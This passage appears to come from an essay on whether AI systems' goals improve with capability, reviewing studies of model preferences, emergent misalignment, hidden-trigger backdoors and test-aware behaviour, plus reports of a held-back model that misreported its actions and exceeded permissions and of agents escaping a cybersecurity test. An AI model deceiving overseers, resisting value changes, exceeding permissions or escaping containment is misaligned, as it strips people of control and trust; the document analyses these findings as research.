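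Finally, a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Good test results can mislead even when the model isn't aware of the test. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar et al., 2026) cites work in which some fixes for misbehaviour produced models that passed the standard evaluations but still misbehaved when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the same work and says the fixes made misbehaviour less common but also hid some of what remained.

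### Whether preferences become more alike with scale

The most direct attempt to measure what models value is by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" or "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". Mazeika and colleagues then gave each outcome x an average score μx and a spread σx, chosen so that the following formula matched a model's choices as closely as possible:

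P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the kayak scores 1, ten dollars scores 0 and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose the kayak about 76% of the time. The scores summarise a model's choices well only if those choices are consistent. They would poorly describe a model that preferred the kayak to the money, the money to a horse and the horse to the kayak.

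The fit improved with scale, which Mazeika and colleagues measured by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. A model that chose at random between each pair would produce a cycle like the one with the kayak in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The largest models did so in less than 1% of sets. The outcomes' scores also became more similar across models as scale increased, even among models built by different companies. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that this is because the companies train on overlapping data.

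If these scores described final goals, the result would be evidence against independence, because knowing that a model was large would narrow down what it was likely to value. We still couldn't conclude from it whether capability makes goals better or worse. Larger models generally gave lower scores to outcomes in which an AI gained coercive power, which is reassuring, though some capable models were exceptions. But larger models were also more opposed to having their values changed, which is not reassuring.

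Mazeika and colleagues also changed the preferences of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, by training it to answer like a simulated assembly of American citizens, using a method meant to leave its other abilities intact. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. This is modest evidence about what is possible, since a model of one size could have either set of stated preferences. The similarity among large models may therefore result from what companies happen to do, rather than from a law that ties certain values to a certain level of ability.

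### Whether stated preferences are goals

All of this depends on the answers reflecting something stable in the model. Mazeika and colleagues' most quoted finding was that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same countries. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no middle option, but chose "No preference" in every comparison on a five-point scale that offered it.

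Mazeika and colleagues had tried to allow for indifference. They noticed that a model with no preference often picks "A" whichever outcome comes first, so they asked each question in both orders and averaged the answers, which turns that habit into a 50–50 split. This corrects for complete indifference, but not for a model that leans slightly towards one country when it has to choose but would treat the two equally if it could. But "No preference" is also the answer a developer would want a model to give about nationality, and Mazeika and colleagues point out that a model may deny having such a preference when asked outright. We can't tell from either scale what the model would do if lives depended on it.

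A later study, *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026), gave five models choices between 50 outcomes, either as bare questions or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The broad order hardly changed between tasks (the rankings had an average correlation of 0.96), since saving lives nearly always ranks above receiving money. But on average 60.8% of a model's outcomes changed rank between at least two of the tasks. The rates at which models traded one outcome for another changed more. For the typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest, so a model that treated one of X as worth ten of Y in one task might treat it as worth about 25 in another.

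Some of these changes affected choices that matter for safety. When writing a school essay, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions tested. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other three settings. Trhlik and colleagues also cite Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports that the model's preferences shifted substantially with who was asking and how.

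Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context of the five models, and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, was the least. This result and the finding that preferences become more coherent with scale could both be true, though they seem to conflict. A capable model might be good at working out what each setting calls for, which would make its answers consistent within a setting but different between settings. With only five models, the pattern is only suggestive.

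Other tests found unstable choices. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), 82 models faced a voting problem that set their own interest against a group's, worded in two logically equivalent ways. They chose a given option 4.3% of the time under one wording and 68.8% under the other. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o weighs money now against money later along a smooth curve, much as people do. But *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models have no stable preferences of this kind.

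Even a stable ranking might not be a goal, because a goal should make some difference to what a system does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models' rankings do. They worked out how seven models ranked various outcomes, and the rankings were coherent enough to predict 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt said that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the work without knowing which outcome had been promised.

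The work for high-ranked outcomes won 51.2% of the comparisons (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), so any effect was small. The models could do better, since work written after a plain instruction to try hard won 76.8% of the time. The promised outcome did affect their work when success would fund something harmful, and that work won only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no sponsor.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent preferences in forced choices are not evidence that a model will work towards what it prefers. That seems right for ordinary writing tasks, though a model could have a goal and still not believe that a sponsor in a prompt would fund anything. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their top-ranked option in over 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire. But answering that question is much closer to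 stating a preference than to working towards it. So the trend towards similar preferences is good evidence about what large models say when asked to choose, but only weak evidence about their final goals.

### Narrow training that changes broad behaviour

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on examples of code with security flaws. The model then gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, including that it wanted to harm people or take over the world. They called this emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026). They note that the best-known rate of such answers, about 20%, came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

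Schreiber and Goldstein replicated the effect in GPT-4o, then trained one copy of each of 12 models with public weights on flawed code and another on secure code. They compared how the two copies completed 240 sentences. Given "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code continued "end the friendship", while the copy trained on flawed code described tracking the person down with a gun. Only 2 of the 12 models showed the effect in both of two training runs, and 3 more showed it in one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes another study of public models, in which the rates were well under 1%.

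These results bear most directly on what is possible. The two copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 were the same size and had the same training until the last stage, but they gave very different answers. If the answers reflect goals at all, the same level of capability can go with very different goals, at least among today's models. The experiments are also evidence against the strong form of Heylighen's view, because what a model learned from human writing did not keep its later answers decent.

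These experiments provide much less evidence about how common different goals are, which depends on how often developers train models in this way. If one model in a thousand received such training, it could give bad goals to at most 0.1% of models, even if it worked every time. Developers may also be able to prevent this effect. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of the models during training and found that most had learned to write flawed code before their other answers changed. In 5 of the 7 training runs that produced the effect, stopping early would have prevented it while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill.

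The finding most relevant to independence is that larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and the effect. Models that behaved better beforehand also worsened more. This links capability to bad behaviour, but only among models trained on harmful examples. Larger models could be easier to corrupt and still have better goals on the whole if developers rarely corrupt them.

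The size of the effect also depends on how researchers measure it. They usually have another model score each answer, then report the share that falls below some threshold. *Position* (2026), a paper that asks for stronger evidence in research on misalignment, fine-tuned models on harmless statements of taste and scored them the same way. Of 918 coherent answers from a model trained on aesthetic preferences, 54 (5.9%) counted as misaligned, slightly more than the 4% another team had reported after training on malicious code. Without a comparison group, a rate of 5% does not show that harmful examples caused the misalignment.

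To deal with this problem, Domingues and colleagues trained eight public models on 13 sets of harmful examples and, for 12 of these sets, trained matching models on harmless answers to the same prompts. The matching models showed almost no effect, so the harmful answers seem to have been the cause here. They also scored eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and found that models with the same overall rate could misbehave in quite different ways. We therefore can't tell from a single rate which goal a model has acquired, or whether it has acquired one.

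Fine-tuning that makes a model misaligned may not give it a lasting new goal. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found that a few good examples reversed the misalignment almost at once, but this was largely because the training answers differed in length. When the lengths were made similar, the models could be pushed back and forth between good and bad behaviour repeatedly. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the activity inside a model before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Both findings fit the idea that fine-tuning brings out one of several characters the model could already play, though Domingues and colleagues list this among the explanations that researchers still dispute. A character that a few examples can switch on or off is a hazard for users, but it isn't much like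 the paperclip maximiser, which would protect its goal from change.

### A more capable model that OpenAI held back

The evidence so far comes mostly from experiments on models that were already public. Developers also compare each new model with the last, and in September 2026 OpenAI shelved a release because of one such comparison. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but found in internal tests that it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to exceed its permissions without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

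According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the new model was better at complex tasks and less prone to stopping before the job was done, which OpenAI calls "model laziness". So capability rose while behaviour got worse in at least two respects. That counts against any simple rule that models behave better as they become more capable, and against Thorstad's expectation that failures become rarer. But this is one comparison between two versions from one company, and OpenAI still had to investigate the cause.

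It also doesn't show that GPT-6.1 Astra had a bad final goal. A model that cared only about completing the user's task could overstep its permissions and misreport its work to get the task done. Jain said that it was hard to find the right balance between keeping a model within its limits and letting it push through obstacles. If so, training that makes a model more persistent could also make it more likely to overstep, whatever its final goal. The OpenAI agents that escaped a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, were trying to complete their assignment, according to Digital Trends. Their behaviour was dangerous, and it is evidence about what such systems do under pressure to succeed, but many different final goals could explain it.

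If companies hold back the models that do badly in tests, the released ones will look better than the full set their methods produce. The released models are the right evidence for how safe the products are, but a study of how training shapes goals also needs to count the unreleased ones.

### How much a clean record can show

Suppose that evaluators found a way to recognise bad goals and examined n systems, each built independently by the same general method, without finding any. The true frequency of bad goals, p, could still be above zero. The chance that all n systems are good is (1 − p)ⁿ, and we can ask how large p would have to be for that chance to fall to 5%:

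(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This value is the 95% upper confidence bound on p. If p were higher, a record this clean would occur less than one time in 20.

| Systems examined, none with a bad goal | 95% upper bound on the frequency of bad goals |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 299 | 1% |

Twenty good systems in a row are therefore compatible with one system in eight having a bad goal. The bound isn't an estimate, so someone with other reasons to expect good goals could reasonably think p is much lower, but the 20 systems alone can't establish that.

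Real tests also miss things. If a test recognises a bad goal only with probability d, a system passes with probability 1 − d × p, and the bound becomes:

p = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / d

With 20 systems and a test that catches half of the bad goals, the bound doubles to 28%. If the test catches one in ten, the formula gives a number above 1, so the clean record puts no limit on p.

The formula also assumes that the systems are independent, meaning that one system's having a good goal doesn't make it more likely that another does. For example, 20 models might come from five companies, each of which uses one recipe for all its models. If every model from a company has the same kind of goal, the 20 models are only five draws, and the bound is 45% instead of 14%. If the five companies' data and methods are so similar that their models would all turn out good or all turn out bad, there is only one draw,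 and the bound is 95%. Statisticians call this number of independent draws the sample's effective size.

Studies of language models have this problem. Mazeika and colleagues used 33 models for most of their experiments, but only seven developers built them, and 23 belong to the Llama and Qwen families. If all 33 had passed a perfect test for bad goals, the upper bound on the rate of bad goals would be 9% if they counted as 33 independent systems but 35% if they counted as seven. Even seven may be too many, since larger models from different developers had similar preferences, perhaps because of shared training data.

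Models can also pick up misalignment from other models. In an experiment in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers trained a version of GPT-4.1 on flawed code, which made it misaligned, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence that contained a number with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. That model could become misaligned too. Developers who train a new model on an older one's output may therefore pass on its faults even after checking the data, and the two models then provide less evidence than two independent ones would.

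Dependence between models can sometimes help evaluators. If every model built with one recipe has the same kind of goal, they can learn about all of them by thoroughly examining one. This would be very useful to a company that kept its recipe fixed. But companies change their data and methods from one model to the next, and GPT-6.1 Astra differed from its predecessor in ways that OpenAI did not want.

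### Higher levels of capability

Even a large, independent sample with a perfect test gives an upper bound on the chance of a bad goal only at the levels of capability in the sample. Most of the argument about superintelligence concerns higher levels, where the sample sets no bound.

Schreiber and Goldstein's results show how this can go wrong, although they measured a response to harmful training and not final goals. Nine of their 12 public models had fewer than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and none of the nine became misaligned in both training runs. Someone who tested only these nine and treated them as independent would have put the upper bound at 28%. Of the three larger models, two became misaligned in both runs. The bound could have been accurate for the smaller models and still a poor guide to the larger ones.

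Tests may also become less reliable as capability increases. Suppose that a test catches 90% of bad goals in weak systems but only 30% in strong ones, because strong systems more often recognise that they are being tested. If twenty systems of each kind pass, the 95% upper bound on the share with bad goals is about 15% for weak systems and 46% for strong ones. Some bad goals may also have no visible effect until a system is capable enough to act on them, so even perfect behaviour at lower levels of capability would not rule them out.

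A trend across several levels of capability is better evidence than a result at one. If bad goals appeared in 8%, 4% and 2% of systems at three successive levels, 1% would be a reasonable guess for the next, provided that developers kept using the same method and whatever was reducing the rate continued to work. To make such a forecast, researchers would need many systems at each level, a test that worked equally well at all levels, and a way to distinguish final goals from means and from roles. At present, capability rankings change with the task, and several different goals could explain the misbehaviour researchers observe.
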